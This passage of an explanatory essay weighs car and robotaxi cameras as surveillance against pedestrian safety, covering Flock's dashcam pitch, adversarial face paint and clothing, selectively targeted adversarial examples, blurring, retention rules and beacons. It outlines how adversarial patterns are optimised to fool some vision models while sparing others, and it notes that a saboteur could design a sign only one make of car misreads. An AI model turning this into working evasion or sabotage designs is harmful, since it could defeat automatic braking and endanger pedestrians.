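Ordinary cars could become part of the same network. 404 Media's *Flock Pitched a Plan To Turn Uber and Lyft Drivers Into Roaming Surveillance Vehicles* revealed a presentation by Flock, the plate-reader company, describing a plan to scan number plates with dashcams in around 350,000 ride-hail and delivery vehicles. According to The Next Web's *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers into a roaming surveillance network*, the dashcams would have come from the company Nexar, and the presentation went to the office of Georgia's attorney general. Flock says it never carried out the deal.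 It is unclear whether the drivers would have known. The plan is evidence of demand for moving cameras, but it doesn't show police repurposing a braking system, because these dashcams don't control a car's brakes. Wieland (2026), in *According To Leaked Pitch, Flock Cameras Were Once Nearly Put In Ubers And Lyfts*, points out that no US federal law would prevent such a scheme.

### Why "hide only from surveillance cameras" is poor advice

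A pattern that fools street cameras but not cars wouldn't fully hide its wearer from surveillance, because the pictures a Waymo uses to avoid hitting people at a demonstration can also be used to find them later. A pattern that doesn't fool the car's detector leaves the wearer easy to find in its recordings, and one that does might keep the car from braking for them.

The wearer may lose less privacy by staying visible to the car than this suggests. Detectives who obtain a clip of a particular street at a particular time can watch it themselves, and a patterned shirt doesn't hide the wearer from them. If anything, it makes the wearer easier to follow from one clip to the next. The pattern would matter more if police searched thousands of hours of footage with software, which might miss the wearer. For most of the requests described above, though, privacy depends on what the company recorded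 and kept.

### Hiding the face and leaving the body visible

Face paint is a fairly simple compromise. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, optimised stripes and chevrons that people can paint on their faces in five to ten minutes. They painted 20 volunteers, took 1,120 photographs and tested ten face-recognition models. Without paint, the models correctly matched faces 99.5% of the time on average. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the most effective optimised pattern reduced it to 80.2%.

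The paint usually failed on real faces, and several of the stronger models still scored above 90%. The same design had cut accuracy to 26.2% in computer-generated pictures of painted faces, making this another case of a design working far better in simulation than on real people. However, the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which favours the software, and several volunteers could no longer unlock their phones with their faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest the paint might work better when software has to pick one person out of an enormous database.

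They didn't test person detection. A car would probably still detect the wearer, because the paint leaves the rest of the body unchanged. An inexpensive test with a painted dummy would show whether it does.

The paint takes time to apply, makes the wearer conspicuous, and may cause legal trouble at a German demonstration. Someone could use it to escape arrest, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that covering the face is simpler and hides it better. The Luxembourg Army funded their work, and they mention military uses, so people other than protesters might want the paint.

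### Patterns that only some models misread

A more ambitious idea is a pattern that fools surveillance software and leaves a car's detector unharmed. It began with soldiers in mind. *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* imagines deceiving an enemy's classifier on a battlefield without confusing one's own. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, developed the idea in a journal article. In simplified form, the designer looks for a small change δ to a picture x, whose correct label is y, that solves

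minimise L_friend(x + δ, y) − L_enemy(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L_friend and L_enemy measure how wrong each model is, so the best δ keeps the friend model right while making the enemy model wrong. The conference paper reports that this always fooled the enemy model and never fooled the friend model. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, one of the easiest datasets in the field.

Photographs of people had already given similar results. *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (2017) altered photos to fool some recognisers and spare others. Accuracy changed as follows:

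| Recognisers to fool | Recognisers to spare | Accuracy of those to fool | Accuracy of those to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 87.8% to 4.0% | – |
| One | One | 87.8% to 8.7% | 83.8% to 97.9% |
| Two | Two | 87.4% to 17.7% | 87.0% to 97.7% |
| Two, with a larger change | Two | 87.4% to 3.8% | 87.0% to 97.8% |

The spared recognisers did better on the altered photos than on the originals, because the change pushed them towards the right answer. In principle, a shirt could make its wearer more visible to a car than plain clothes would. But sparing more models makes the others harder to fool unless the change to the picture is larger, and a garment would have to spare the recognisers in every make of car on the road.

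Newer methods don't require knowing which models they need to fool. *Only My Model On My Data* (2024) aims to fool unknown models while one authorised model, whose workings the designer can see, still reads the picture correctly. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) limits how much performance the authorised model may lose and sets a minimum loss for every other model, without assuming anything about those others. In both cases, the owner alters a file before sharing it. A pedestrian can't edit a camera's image before a model processes it, and nobody appears to have tested a clothing pattern designed to fool other models while letting a car recognise the wearer.

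Even a successful test might not help for long. Carmakers would have to give garment designers access to their detectors, and keep doing so after every update. The pattern would also have to fool every untested surveillance camera without fooling any untested car, although their models have learned to detect people from similar cues. The biggest problem is that a police force could run the carmaker's detector itself, and surveillance companies would want to buy any model guaranteed to detect the wearer.

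A saboteur could also use the method to design a sign or shirt that only one make of car misreads. Testers who tried it on other makes would find nothing wrong.

### Sensors that record shape instead of faces

Lidar, radar and depth cameras can detect a body without photographing a face. They are the most attractive option where a fixed safety system only has to detect that somebody is there. For example, a pedestrian crossing that gives slow walkers more time doesn't have to identify them, and a printed shirt wouldn't hide them from lidar. The city pays for the sensor, and pedestrians don't have to do anything.

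These sensors can't replace a car's cameras, because the car still has to read signs and traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis have lidar and radar, and some also carry 29 cameras. Adding shape sensors to a camera-only car would make it better at finding people but wouldn't give them any more privacy, and the buyer would pay for the sensors.

Shape can also help identify people. Albert and colleagues list gait, the way a person walks, among the things a state could use when face recognition fails, and a detailed lidar recording of someone walking contains much of the same information. A shape sensor could also trigger loitering alerts, even in the dark, and no clothing pattern would hide the person in the doorway from it. Coarse sensors that delete each measurement after use would avoid most of the risk of identification, but they could still trigger alerts.

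### Blurring and short retention

Waymo told Bloomberg that it blurs faces and number plates in the footage it hands over, to protect bystanders. This has already frustrated the police, and two of the San Francisco warrants mentioned the "fogging" and asked for "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings instead.

Deleting footage can hide people even more effectively. In January 2026, a burglar took a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, loaded the boot with stolen men's clothes and left in the same car. By the time police served a warrant in April, Waymo had deleted the video from inside the car and blurred the faces in the outside video, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). The account details didn't lead to a suspect either. Measures that protect other people's privacy made it harder to find the studio's burglar, though a faster investigation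 might have obtained the interior video before it was deleted.

If a company stores the original video and blurs only the copy it releases, a court can order it to hand over the original. The car can prevent this by blurring faces before it saves anything. Waymo hasn't said publicly how long it keeps video, so people on the street can't judge how well they are protected. Blurring software also has to find a face before it can blur it, so someone in make-up designed to defeat face detection might be the only person in the clip whose face is left clear.

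Deleting footage quickly could also destroy evidence of a carmaker's failures. An injured pedestrian may need the recording to show that the brakes never responded. One solution would be to delete ordinary footage within days but require companies to keep the minute around any collision or emergency stop, along with the detector's scores. The scores take up little space and don't show anyone's face, so the company could keep them longer. A regulator should set these rules, because a company that writes its own could decide after an accident that the video was due for deletion.

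### Limits on reuse

Both safeguards currently depend on company policy, at least in the United States. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order and contests requests that are too broad. Cruise told Vice in 2022 that it might share footage voluntarily when public safety was at risk. A law could limit the use of safety camera footage to driving, safety research and accident investigation, and require police to name a specific crime, place and time before they get footage for any other purpose. It could also ban continuous license plate scanning by private cars. A warrant requirement would not have covered the scanning Flock planned, because Flock would have collected the data itself.

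The EU already has a general rule of this kind. Its data protection law, the GDPR, bars organisations from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for, although governments can make exceptions for criminal investigations.

Stricter rules would mostly disadvantage victims, police and people whom the footage could clear. The harm may be modest. Schneier (2023), in *Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels*, quotes text saying that in a few of the cases Bloomberg examined, lawyers and police said the video had played no part or was only a formality. That sample was small and dates from when there were far fewer robotaxis. The more serious weakness of stricter rules is that a legislature can add exceptions once the cameras are widespread.

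Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology at MIT, told NPR that a problem arises if companies use a duty to report crimes as a pretext for collecting data indiscriminately. He also questions whether driverless cars have to monitor people at all, since privacy-preserving technology exists. Of the options here, limits on recording and reuse seem the best, because they don't reduce the car's ability to detect people or require pedestrians to wear anything.

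### Garment tests and shared test sets

Until such limits exist, people will keep buying anti-surveillance patterns, and sellers could at least test how their products affect cars' automatic brakes. A useful label would name the cars, speeds and lighting used in the test. Even a label reading "not tested with automatic brakes" would be better than no warning. Sellers may already have a legal duty to warn buyers.

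Track tests are expensive for a small clothing company, especially one like noRecognition that gives every item a different pattern. Carmakers might also cite a label to blame the wearer, and a list of cars that fail the tests would help anyone who wanted to cause a crash.

Carmakers and regulators could share the cost of testing by filming people in reflective workwear, costumes, school bags and adversarial prints, then comparing how often each detector misses them. Camera companies could misuse the films by training on them. To limit this, the organisers could publish only the footage of workwear, costumes and bags, which nobody wears to escape surveillance. They could keep the adversarial prints on their own computers, run each carmaker's software there and release only the scores. Keeping the prints secret would also make it harder for carmakers to train for the test, but it wouldn't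 protect wearers for long, because anyone can generate similar patterns with published code.

### Beacons, dress rules and who has to change

A pedestrian could also carry a beacon, such as a phone or tag that broadcasts its position to nearby cars. The radio signal can reach a car from behind a parked van, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. But a phone's location can easily be off by several metres, which is enough to confuse someone on the pavement with someone in the road.

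A beacon could expose its owner to the tracking they want to avoid. If it broadcasts a fixed number, receivers can follow the owner along a street. Changing the number every few minutes would make this harder, though it would still be possible on a quiet street. Pranksters could also stop traffic by broadcasting signals for pedestrians who don't exist.

The worst danger is to people without a beacon. Suppose 90% of pedestrians carry beacons, and a car estimates from its other sensors that a faint shape ahead has a 0.005 chance of being a person, which is above the basic braking threshold of 0.001. If the car treats the missing signal as evidence, the estimate falls to about 0.0005 and the car doesn't brake. The shape might be a child without a phone or somebody with a flat battery. Software should therefore let a beacon's signal raise the estimated chance that someone is there, but never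 lower the estimate because a signal is missing.

The main objection to beacons and dress rules is that they shift the burden to people outside the car, who didn't choose to buy it and may not be able to afford a beacon. A rule against patterned shirts near traffic would also make it an offence to dress for privacy in most of a city. Roadworkers show how unfair this can become, since they already wear what safety rules require and some cars brake worse because of it.

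Supporters reply that cars often stay on the road for more than a decade, so pedestrians can't wait for all of them to be replaced. This argument is much stronger for clothes than for beacons, because an old car has no receiver and would need an upgrade to detect a beacon. The cars in ADAC's study responded more reliably to an ordinary high-visibility vest than to reflective workwear. If further tests found an arrangement of strips that both drivers and existing cars respond to, employers could issue it with the next uniform order, years before the last affected car was scrapped.
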